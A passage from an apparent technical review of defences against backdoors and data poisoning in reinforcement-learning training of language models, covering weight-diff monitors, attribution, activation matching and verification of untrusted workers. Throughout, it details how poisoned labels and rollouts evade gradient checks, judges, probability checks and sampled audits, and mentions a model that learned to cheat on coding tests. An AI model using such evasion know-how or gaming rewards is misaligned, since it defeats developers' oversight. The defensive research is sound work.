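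The attack is therefore equally strong throughout training. If an attacker flips 100 labels, the gradient over the full dataset shifts by the same amount at every step, the sum of the 100 labels' difference vectors, so a monitor that looks for sudden changes in the gradient won't detect the attack.

The direction of a single gradient doesn't help either. The gradients for the true and the flipped label both lie along d, and a flipped label produces exactly the same gradient as an honest label from an annotator who preferred the other response. The length is more informative, because the two gradients are equally long at q = 0.5 but the flipped one is nine times as long at q = 0.9 (0.9 against 0.1). A longer gradient here is equivalent to a higher loss, which the defender can see only after the model has learned the right preference from other pairs. RankPoison also avoids flips that would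 cause a very high loss.

Yang and colleagues also show that an attacker can't always succeed with only a few flips. In their DPO setting, one flip moves the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a training setting. If the attacker's target requires a total shift of length 10 and β is 0.1, the attack needs at least 50 flips. But a defender doesn't know the target, so can't calculate this minimum. The attacker looks for pairs whose shifts add up to the required total, and each pair may look ordinary.

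Most reward models are neural networks, where the exact result applies only to the final layer, whose input features change during training. The flipped label still can't be distinguished from the honest disagreement, because the training algorithm receives identical data in both cases.

### Tracing a behaviour back to rollouts

A developer who has noticed a suspicious behaviour can use data attribution to look for the rollouts that taught it to the policy. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to online RL with PPO. The developer picks a target, such as the log-probability of a certain action in a certain state, and computes its gradient. The influence of a training record is the dot product of that gradient with the record's own gradient. A positive influence means that the record made the action more likely.

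If the gradient of the target is (1, 0), a record with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 2. A record with gradient (0.5, 3) has an influence of 0.5, even though its gradient is longer. The record's gradient includes the advantage here because the investigator wants to know how much the record changed the policy.

In one example, Hu and colleagues traced how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or other actions with a negative one, in varied traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from similar situations. By the time the policy had converged, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. An investigation therefore needs saved rollouts and checkpoints from the period when the behaviour was forming.

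If the developer hasn't noticed any particular behaviour, the target can be the agent's return. Hu and colleagues found that the records that harmed learning most tended to have inaccurate advantages, often with the wrong sign. Falsified rewards also produce wrong advantages, so the method might catch them. Filtering out harmful records let agents reach the same performance in 20% to 67% fewer training rounds. In an RLHF experiment with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, filtering removed about half of the data and cut the total runtime to roughly a quarter. The errors in these experiments came from ordinary estimation, though, and an attacker could make falsified ones harder to find. The method scores each record against the other records from the same round, using their recorded advantages. If an attacker has falsified many of the rewards, the poisoned records will raise each other's scores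 and may look beneficial. A separate set of trusted rollouts would be a safer reference. Even then, a backdoor that leaves the clean return unchanged has little effect on this target.

The scores are also rough. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-IF* that the scores cover only one training round, while a record can keep affecting the policy through later updates and through the rollouts that the changed policy produces. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some records that looked harmful in the short term helped over several rounds. Liu and colleagues developed a score that follows these effects into later rounds, and tested it by removing subsets of the data and retraining over two rounds. On two simulated walking robots, the predicted effects had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the actual effects, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a single-round method.

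A correlation of 0.2 can be useful for filtering, where many small errors average out. With the new scores, agents needed 43% fewer rollouts on average to match standard training. But a correlation of 0.2 is much too weak to justify blaming one rollout, or the person who supplied it, for a backdoor.

Both methods were developed for PPO, and GRPO adds a complication because the advantages in a group depend on each other. If a developer removes one of two correct responses from a group of eight, the other's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.45. The dot product for the removed response doesn't include that change, so the scores would have to apply to whole groups or account for the recalculated advantages.

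Attribution may also lead to the wrong source when a behaviour reinforces itself. In the experiment by Blagoev and colleagues, an honest participant's model began to write the planted phrase on its own. From then on, an investigator using a single-round score would trace the phrase to that participant's rollouts. To find the attacker, the investigator would have to trace how the injected rollouts affected later ones. The full version of the score by Liu and colleagues includes this effect, but it made almost no difference in their two-round tests, and for filtering they use a version that omits it and needs less computation. They caution that the effect may be larger in other settings, which could well include a phrase spreading from one model's rollouts to another's.

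## Can changes in weights and activations reveal a backdoor during training?

The policy's weights accumulate the updates from every per-sample gradient. Gradient Fingerprint and the attribution methods need individual rollouts, but a developer with two checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different points in training) can subtract one from the other even if nobody kept the rollouts. If a backdoor is forming, the difference may contain a direction of change that ordinary inputs rarely use.

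### Why a backdoor might stand out in the weights

A layer's weight matrix W turns an activation a, the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the network, into Wa. If training changes W by ΔW, the layer's output for that activation changes by ΔW·a. A singular value decomposition splits the change into separate parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, the matching u is the direction the layer adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect.

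*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proves that if gradient descent trains a matrix repeatedly on the same input, the total change to the matrix has rank one. A fixed trigger comes close to this case because its text is nearly the same each time, whereas ordinary prompts vary.

Suppose training makes 10,000 ordinary updates to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, all in unrelated directions, and 100 poisoned updates that all point the same way. Each update has length 1. The ordinary updates add up to a total length of about √10,000 = 100, spread over 4,096 directions, or about 1.6 in each. The poisoned updates make up only 1% of the training, but they add up to a length of 100 in a single direction.

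Updates from untampered training are also related to one another. If every rewarded answer ends in the same format, that habit produces a strong direction too. The strength of a direction is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and Zhong and Raghunathan look instead at which inputs activate it.

### Watch the Weights

Their method has four steps.

1. Subtract. In each layer, take the two matrices that write into the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), and subtract the earlier model's version from the later one's.
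2. Find directions. Decompose each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer. The monitor ignores the last three layers.
3. Calibrate. Run ordinary conversations through the later model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between it and the activation of any token. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1.
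4. Monitor. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction by more than a small tolerance, then widen the range to include it.

In the backdoor experiments, the ordinary conversations came from 50,000 chats in two public datasets, with a tenth held back to measure false positives.

Recording a minimum and a maximum gives a simple limit on false alarms. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source as n − 1 earlier ones, each of the n is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with the same probability. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 monitored layers and 1,160 directions, so 45,000 calibration chats give a limit of about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions react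 to the same unusual chats and because of the tolerance.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present.

| Backdoored models | Triggered prompts flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, LoRA: five models | 100%, 100%, 100%, 97.0%, 27.3% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Supervised, all weights: averages for three trigger types | 100%, 100%, 93.1% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
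| PPO: five models | 98.7% to 100% | 0.70% on average |

The method flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses in eight of these nine set-ups, at a false-positive rate below 1%, though the paper's summary reports this result for all nine. In the other set-up, a LoRA model, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts, and 67% once the model had finished its response. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, some of which are common in ordinary chats, so calibration had already treated them as normal. When they retrained the model with rarer words, the figures rose only to 53% and 70%, but the retrained model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

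### The models poisoned through PPO

The five PPO models matter most here because their backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, using Rando and Tramèr's method. Zhong and Raghunathan compared these models with the original Llama 2 model before any chat training, so the difference included all the legitimate changes from that training as well as the backdoor. The monitor still caught nearly every triggered prompt before the model generated any output. On a different set of chats, the false-positive rate was as high as 1.3%.

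These may not be results on RL, because there is some doubt about how the models were trained. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested two of the five and describe them as trained with DPO, which uses no rollouts.

A simpler monitor, which measured only the distance between the two models' activations on each prompt and ignored the direction, did much worse on the same models. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two models but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the other three. Legitimate safety training had also moved the activations a long way. Between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without the trigger exceeded the threshold, so the size of the change mostly showed that the model had learned to refuse.

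Detection is also less reliable without the earlier checkpoint. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the final weights alone, detection stayed at 100% for two of the PPO models but fell to between 6% and 41% for the other three, with false positives near 10%.

### Using the monitor during training

In the supervised runs that updated all the weights, the backdoors began to work reliably at around step 250. By step 100, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three trigger types, and 71% to 84% for the third. But half of the training examples in these runs contained a trigger, so after 100 steps of four examples each, the model had seen about 200 triggered examples. The RLVR backdoor of Guo and colleagues used about 2% poisoned prompts, so its direction might take longer to become distinguishable from the ordinary changes.

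The monitor flags individual inputs, so it can detect a backdoor only when it is run on an input that contains the trigger. In some attacks, the training data includes such inputs. If an attacker plants 200 poisoned prompts in a training set of 8,200, the trigger appears in every epoch, and a developer could run every training prompt through the monitor. If the monitor caught all 200 and wrongly flagged 1% of the 8,000 clean prompts, it would flag 280 prompts, 200 of them poisoned, which is few enough for one person to read.

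That estimate depends on good calibration. If the developer calibrates on the training prompts, the poisoned ones widen the normal range and later triggers can go undetected. Calibrating on ordinary chats avoids this, but hard mathematics problems may then look unusual. The best calibration set would be problems similar to the training prompts but from a trusted source. The developer should also freeze the ranges, because the standard method widens them after each flag and could treat the second triggered prompt as normal. Each new checkpoint has new directions, so the developer has to calibrate again.

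### Reading the weight change without a trigger

Model diffing, the study of what changed between two models, can be used to look for a backdoor when no triggered input is available. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use the same kind of output directions as Watch the Weights. For each direction, they rank the vocabulary by how much more likely the direction would make each token. If training has taught the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top.

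The simplest way to translate a direction from the middle of the network is to apply the model's output layer to it directly, but this ignores everything the later layers do. Petrowitsch and colleagues got better results with the J++-lens, which uses a matrix for each layer to estimate how a small change there would affect the final layer. The lens needs fitting only once for each base model.

They built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter model and trained one of them in two ways, which made six settings. Each had a variant that was penalised during training for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. In 11 of the resulting 12 settings, applying the J++-lens to the weight differences ranked a word linked to the backdoor in the top ten of about 72,600.

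For the whale backdoor, a comparison of the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale word first. In the penalised variant, the best whale word fell to place 8,582, while the weight comparison still ranked one first. A backdoor can evidently leave very little trace in what a model does on clean inputs and still leave one in its weights. (The weight comparison fails under other manipulations, such as reordering the network's hidden units, that the output comparison survives.)

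All these models were trained on supervised examples, so the study gives no detection rate for RL. Its control models are still useful for judging any comparison of checkpoints. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the method found refusal words such as "illegal" and "sorry", but in the LoRA version it ranked them just as high in the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which training caused in both models.

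Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by ranking every token by how strongly it activated the input patterns that training had changed. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it again ranked as high in the control, because a model that often sees a strange word in training learns to recognise it even if the word has no effect.

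An untampered RL run can also change a model's refusals. Llama 3's safety score, for example, fell after clean mathematics training. The nearest equivalent of a control would be a second run without the suspicious prompts, which would roughly double the compute. The ranking is also better at exposing backdoors that have a characteristic word. The researchers chose the target words used in the scores because they already knew the behaviour, whereas a developer would have to notice those words in the lists. "Whale" would stand out in a model trained on algebra, but a backdoor that weakens security checks in code might produce only ordinary programming terms.

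### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with ordinary training changes by teaching them to a second model. They start from an anchor, a public model assumed to be clean, and fine-tune a copy of it until its activations match those of the suspect model on ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σ over layers of ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

averaged over the prompts x, where h is a layer's activation. In practice, they divide each layer's term by the size of the suspect's activation, so that the last layers don't dominate.

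The copy, called the reference, learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including harmless changes of style, but not a behaviour that none of those prompts evoke. The two models' activations should therefore differ on a prompt near the trigger. The score is the sum, over all layers, of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't need to generate a response.

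Someone still has to supply the prompts that the method scores. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each, on subjects that users commonly raise. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The method ranks the groups, and an investigator reads them starting with the highest-ranked.

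In the main example, the model inserts a quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The average group scored 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which don't trigger the backdoor, scored about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the average. An investigator who saw this group ranked first would have good reason to examine prompts about Harry Potter next.

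The researchers measured the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the groups are ordered from most to least relevant. Across eight backdoored models, nDCG ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Prompts that contained the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

For the two models from the disputed PPO set, no group resembled the trigger, which was an arbitrary string. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives. The ranking pointed to the behaviour that the attacker had altered but did not reveal the trigger. Some of the difference from the anchor may be unrelated to the attack, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model and two chat models often handle harmful requests differently.

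One suspect model clearly did come from RL, having learned to cheat on coding tasks during training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Of the 518 groups of prompts, the one about automated grading scored highest, nine standard deviations above the average. However, nearly all of this model's RL was on tasks of that kind. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the score may reflect only the subject of the RL training, and that this would be hard to separate from a disposition to cheat. A benign run on mathematics could likewise push every group of mathematics prompts to the top. Adding trusted mathematics problems to the matching data should reduce that effect, because the reference model would then learn the new skill too.

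### A signal before the backdoor works

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method at different stages of training the Harry Potter backdoor. The group about Harry Potter entered the top 5% of scores within the first few dozen steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts that should not have triggered it. Its score then kept rising until the backdoor became stable.

This would give a developer only a faint early warning, because about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5% at any time, even if nothing is wrong. The researchers knew which group to watch, but a developer wouldn't, and would probably notice it only later, when it had risen to the top ten or so. Comparing rankings from successive checkpoints might help, since a group that climbs steadily is more suspicious than one that appears in the top 5% only once.

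The curve comes from a single training run with one backdoor. The run was supervised, and about 5% of the examples contained the trigger while another 5% were near misses with normal answers. The near misses teach the model to recognise the exact condition, which may strengthen the signal, and an attacker who uses RL may not include any.

Each point on the curve requires a new reference, which takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run. The developer could reduce this by starting from the previous reference. The developer could also use its own checkpoint from before RL as the anchor, which would be better than what an outside auditor would have. With an anchor from a different model family, nDCG for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The tests covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not include models that write long chains of reasoning,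 which are the main product of RLVR.

### Sparse autoencoders and reward models

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the f values are zero. A person can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

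To check a reward model for a backdoor, a developer could collect pairs of responses on which the suspect model and a clean one disagree, then look for features that are active in those pairs but rarely elsewhere. In the attack by Rando and Tramèr, the trigger reversed the reward model's usual preference for the safer response, so a feature for the trigger should often be active in the pairs on which the two models disagree.

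The dictionary must first contain that feature, and Zhong and Raghunathan point out that it won't if the autoencoder was trained without enough triggered examples. They cite a benchmark in which the F1 of autoencoder features fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the share of examples containing the concept fell from half to 1%. Much of that drop may come from F1 itself, which falls when positive cases are rare, but the difficulty remains for a preference dataset with 0.5% poisoned pairs. A developer can at least train the autoencoder on those pairs, which someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have.

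### Activations in game-playing agents

A developer could record the normal range of a game-playing agent's activations in trusted episodes, then flag states whose activations fall outside it. A simulator makes this calibration data easy to collect. But an agent keeps reaching new states as it learns, and the first time it reaches a new level of a game, its activations may be as unusual as those caused by a trigger. A monitor would therefore need new trusted episodes from each checkpoint.

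Comparing weights is also harder when training starts from random weights, as it often does in games, because the difference from the starting point then includes nearly everything the agent has learned. Comparing two later checkpoints removes most of the ordinary skill from the difference, but it works only if the backdoor developed between them.

### What each method needs

| Method | Model for comparison | Ordinary data | Triggered inputs | Main cost |
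|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | Earlier checkpoint | Tens of thousands of chats | At least one, to raise a flag | Calibration at every checkpoint |
| Weight differences read as words | Earlier checkpoint | Generic text and unrelated test questions, to fit the lens once | None | Reading the word lists |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Clean model, preferably a close relative | 3,000 to 30,000 prompts | Prompts near the trigger or the altered behaviour | A short fine-tuning run at every checkpoint |
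| Sparse autoencoder | None, or a clean reward model | Large sample of activations | Enough for the trigger to become a feature | Training the autoencoder and reading its features |

Reading the weight differences as words takes the least compute, so a developer could do it at every checkpoint and use activation-matched fine-tuning only on runs that look suspicious. The monitoring method in *Watch the Weights* can continue after training, when users may supply the trigger that the training data lacked.

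The choice of earlier checkpoint determines what a comparison can find. If the developer compares the current model with the checkpoint from just before RL, the difference covers the whole run, including every legitimate change. Using the previous checkpoint instead leaves fewer legitimate changes to sort through, but a backdoor that grows slowly adds little to each difference. If the attacker planted the backdoor in pretraining, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, both checkpoints already contain it, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels it out.

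## How can contributions from untrusted machines be checked?

A developer who compares two checkpoints has to trust the machines that produced them. In decentralised RL, several parties, some of whom may be strangers, contribute computing power to one training run. RL suits this arrangement because much of the computation goes into generating rollouts, which are text and take little bandwidth to send. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from machines that anyone could contribute, while a trusted cluster computed the updates. The outside machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

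Other arrangements give participants more power. In the one that Blagoev and colleagues study, each participant trains its own copy of the model on everyone's rollouts, with no central trainer. In federated RL, participants keep their rollouts and send gradients to a server, which averages them.

### Four attacks through shared rollouts

Blagoev and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with four participants, one of whom was malicious and supplied 25% of the rollouts. The attacker tried to teach the honest participants' models a habit without lowering the reward. The table shows how often those models displayed the habit within 100 training steps, averaged over five runs, and how two defences affected that rate.

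| Habit | No defence | Token-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% within 40 steps | Stopped | Stopped |
| Importing an attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Getting one simple sum wrong | About 90% | Not stopped | Spread until about step 50, then faded |
| Writing needlessly long responses | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

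The paper's summary lists the false sum among the attacks that the defences prevent. This overstates their success, because a developer who stopped training at step 50 would have had a poisoned model.

An attacker doesn't need a large share of the rollouts. Suppose poisoned responses make up a share p of a group and are the only ones to earn reward. Each then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and multiplying by p gives their combined push, √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.43 at p = 0.25 and 0.22 at p = 0.05, so cutting the attacker's share by a factor of five only roughly halves the push. The push weakens as honest models start to solve the problems, so the attack is most dangerous early in training.

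A coordinator can limit the damage from malicious participants by dividing the responses to each prompt among many machines. When all participants contributed responses to the same prompts, the inserted phrase stopped spreading at very low levels of malicious participation. The false sum spread almost as well with fewer attackers when each participant answered its own prompts, because an attacker supplied every response to those prompts.

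A validator can also stop participants from choosing their prompts. In the run by Jaghouar and colleagues, a formula based on the worker's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined which prompts the worker had to answer, and the validator repeated the calculation to check them. This would hinder the false-sum attack, which relied on picking problems that contain that sum. Hiding the correct answers from participants helps less. When Blagoev and colleagues tried this against the inserted-phrase and long-response attacks, the attacker used the most common answer among its own samples instead.

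### Why unusual rewards are a poor signal

Blagoev and colleagues reject discarding responses with outlying rewards, although filters in other kinds of shared training often discard outliers. Their reason is that an unusual reward is often a sign of progress. Early in training, the model seldom solves a problem and has to learn from the few attempts that succeed by chance.

If a filter removes the only correct answer in a group of 12 responses as an outlier, the remaining 11 rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A poisoned response that solves the problem earns the same reward as an honest correct one, so the filter can't separate them. The filter also fails when half of the group is poisoned, because the poisoned rewards are then too common to be outliers.

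Checking for impossible rewards is still worthwhile, and Jaghouar and colleagues rejected submissions with values outside set limits. But the workers in that run executed the code tests themselves, so a worker could report a reward of 1 for a failed test and stay within the limits. The trainer would have to rerun the test to detect the false report.

A KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from the original model, is no substitute for a filter. Blagoev and colleagues tested one at two strengths and found that it gave minimal protection and slowed honest learning.

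### Could the model have written this?

If all participants hold the same weights, each can run a received response through its own model to see how probable every token was. This takes one pass through the model, which is much faster than generating the text. In these experiments, the software always chose the next token from the 50 most probable ones. Except in rare cases where rounding changes the order, a token ranked lower can't have come from honest sampling, so the check rejects any response that contains one.

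An irrelevant phrase or an unfamiliar code library usually fails this test. The long responses pass because the attacker generated them with the same model, so every token is one the model could have chosen. The attacker sampled up to 80 responses per question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. The false sum probably passes because a wrong digit, though unlikely, is still among the 50 most likely tokens at that point. Training on such responses then makes the wrong digit more likely.

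A stricter limit would reject many honest responses. Suppose the check allowed only the top five tokens, and honest sampling went outside them for 0.5% of tokens. An honest 300-token response would then have a 78% chance of failing. The check also doesn't suit networks in which participants train different models, because each participant would need a copy of everyone else's model.

### Asking another model to judge

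The second defence works with any mixture of models. A separate language model with 14 billion parameters writes a criticism of each response, then accepts or rejects the response. Rejected responses get a reward of zero. Blagoev and colleagues tested several versions of the judge on two kinds of poisoned responses, 100 of each, and on reference solutions from the mathematics dataset.

| Judge | Accepts false sums | Accepts inserted phrases | Accepts honest solutions |
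|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, writes a criticism first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14B, gives only a verdict | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7B, writes a criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32B, writes a criticism first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

If a quarter of the responses contain the inserted phrase, the first judge reduces their share among accepted responses to about 1.6%. The largest judge reduces it only to about 11%, because it often failed to mention that the phrase was irrelevant.

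The first judge also rejects a quarter of the honest solutions, and those rejections do more harm than deleting the responses would. If all 12 responses in a group are correct and the judge rejects three, those three each get an advantage of −1.73. Training then pushes the model away from correct answers written in a style the judge rejects. The judge may reject a larger share of honest solutions in a real run, because those in the test were written as reference answers and a model's own correct work is often less tidy.

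The false sum still spread for 50 steps even though the judge accepted only 1.54% of the examples. One possible reason is that an accepted poisoned response may be the only success in its group, which would give it a very large advantage. If the judge's errors were independent, a group of 12 poisoned responses would have a 17% chance of containing at least one accepted response.

When the model in training served as its own judge, it received no reward for judging well, and in every experiment it ended up accepting everything.

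None of the four attacks was designed to get past either defence. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker could add text that causes the judge to approve a response, but they leave testing this to future work. The acceptance rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the judge.

### Proving that the right model ran

A validator can repeat the worker's computation instead of judging the text, but the two results seldom match exactly, even when the worker is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order varies with the type of GPU, the software and even how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different outputs.

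A validator must therefore allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. Every 32 tokens, the worker's software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. The validator then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and recomputes the values. This can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once.

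Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. The method made no errors in tests. Honest runs on various GPUs and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while hidden instructions in the prompt caused at least 67 and a different model caused at least 125.

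RL poses a harder problem because an attacker could run a slightly altered copy of the current policy. Ong and colleagues concede that small fine-tuning changes are much harder to detect. The policy also changes very little with each update. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights stay the same from one step to the next in the 16-bit format used to run the model, and over 98% across eight steps. They describe a similar activation check on a platform called grail and claim that it stops workers from using outdated or modified checkpoints. A test of that claim would have to use checkpoints only a few updates apart.

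More seriously, the proof shows only that the activations fit the text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a worker can write any text, run it through the correct model and submit a valid proof. All four attacks on shared rollouts could pass this way. The method is better at catching workers who save money by running a smaller model.

### Proving that the model chose the words

Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added checks on the sampling. If a small model writes the text and the large one only produces the proof, many tokens have a probability near zero under the large model. The validator looks for this second cluster in the distribution of token probabilities. The validator also requires a response that stops before the maximum length to end with a stop token whose probability was above 0.1, so that workers can't save effort by cutting responses short. Neither check seems well suited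 to detecting poisoning. A planted phrase of five tokens in a response of 2,000 would barely change the distribution, and the second check doesn't catch responses that are too long.

A validator can be much stricter if it removes the randomness from sampling. Normally, a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeating the calculation perfectly can still produce different text. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses a common form of sampling that adds a random number to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the worker and the validator start their random-number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers and should pick the same token.

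Suppose the validator's highest total is 12.3 and the worker's token has a total of 12.2. Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.1. If the token's total is 4.0 instead, the gap is 8.3, and the worker almost certainly did something other than the assigned computation. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Gaps averaged over 300 tokens almost perfectly separated the correct model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight.

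Shared seeds could block the long responses that pass the other checks. With a fixed seed, each attempt has almost exactly one valid response, so the attacker can't generate 80 and choose the longest. But the trainer has to assign the seed, because a worker who picks it can try seeds until the response suits the attack. Blagoev and colleagues also recommend shared seeds together with exactly reproducible arithmetic, but didn't implement them.

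The tests of Token-DiFR used faulty settings and simulated bugs rather than poisoned text. A wrong setting affects the whole response, but a poisoned response may contain only one wrong digit, which averaging the gaps would hide. For rare bugs, Karvonen and colleagues got better results from scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps, and such scores would probably work better for detecting poisoning too.

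### Checking only some of the work

Validators can save time by checking a random sample of the submitted files. In the run by Jaghouar and colleagues, a worker whose file failed the checks lost its place in the run and paid a penalty. Because workers don't know which files the validator will choose, those who cheat often to earn more money will probably lose more than they gain.

Random checks deter a poisoner less. If the validator checks 10% of files and never misses a bad one, a worker who submits 44 bad files has a 99% chance of being caught, but one who submits five has a 59% chance of getting all of them into training. An attacker who needs only a few poisoned rollouts may not mind losing access afterwards. Removing the attacker doesn't undo the updates made with those rollouts, so the trainer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

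### Re-running the update

When someone else computes the updates, the developer has to verify the new weights. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol in which an auditor repeats one update at a time.

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer makes one update and reports the new weights, the data and the settings.
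3. The auditor repeats the update with the reported data, but changes only the last layer or last few layers.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the update if it exceeds a threshold. Repeated honest runs determine the threshold.

The auditor can check a single update without updating the earlier layers, because the gradient for the last layers depends on the starting weights, which both sides share. Over several updates, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, so the comparison becomes less reliable. Checking can be about three times as fast as training.

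The tests fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on supervised examples, some of which contained a backdoor that the trainer didn't declare. In three models, checking only the last layer was enough to detect the attack when 10% of the samples in the update were poisoned. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, it was enough only when at least 50% were poisoned. That is worrying because Llama was also the easiest to poison at 10%. After a single update at that level, a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests worked 56% of the time. Checking a few more layers improved detection. When the trainer secretly made three extra poisoned updates, the distance more than tripled, so hidden updates were easier to detect than hidden samples.

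The protocol detects false reports about the data but doesn't test whether the data are safe. If a trainer openly reports a poisoned batch, the auditor reproduces the same update and accepts it. In RL, an auditor who receives poisoned rollouts along with the weights would also reproduce the update and accept it, so someone still has to check the rollouts.

Seddik and colleagues also assume that both sides use identical hardware, and they haven't tested RL. The smallest poisoned share they tried was 10%, while the attack by Guo and colleagues poisoned about 2% of prompts. Smaller shares might be detectable if honest runs agreed almost perfectly, since the detection threshold could then be very low.

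### Filtering gradients in federated RL

A server that receives only gradients can't read the rollouts or repeat the sampling. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a single malicious participant can skew a plain average. Since FedPG-BR, a method from 2021, researchers have tried to protect federated RL by removing outlying gradients before averaging. The filter in *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) has three steps:

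1. Measure the distance between every pair of gradients and pick out a provisional group of good ones.
2. Average this group and find the gradient closest to the average.
3. Keep every gradient within a set distance of that one.

Suppose each gradient is a single number. Four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and an attacker sends −5. The honest average is 1.1, so with a distance limit of 0.5 the filter keeps anything from 0.6 to 1.6 and removes the attacker's gradient. If the attacker sends 0.6 instead, it passes the filter and lowers the average to 1.0. This shifts the average by only 9%, but the attacker can repeat it at every update.

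The distance limit has to match the normal spread of honest gradients. *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* uses a limit that changes during training, because the common assumption that one fixed number bounds this spread for every policy doesn't suit the type of policy it uses. A limit that is too tight excludes honest participants whose environments differ from the rest, which is also the problem with filtering unusual rewards.

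Attackers also use updates that are not obvious outliers. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* lists some attacks that send random noise and others that use updates chosen to push the average as far as possible. It also describes a defence in which the server collects some rollouts of its own and combines the resulting gradient with the filtered average. This limits the attacker's influence because part of every update comes from a trusted source. The server could also use its own gradient as the reference point for the filter, although a gradient estimated from a small sample of rollouts is noisy.

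Without a trusted reference, the filter works only if most participants are honest. *PoCQ* (2026) reports this limit for a federated image classification method in which small committees compare each participant's update with the updates they already hold. The method, tested with 20 participants, fails once malicious participants are in the majority. It also struggles with informed attackers who keep their updates within the honest range. The paper suggests checking whether each participant's updates are consistent over time. A participant who sends 0.6 in every round might then stand out from others who are sometimes above the average and sometimes below it, but so might an honest participant with an unusual environment.

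## How often would an honest training run raise the alarm?

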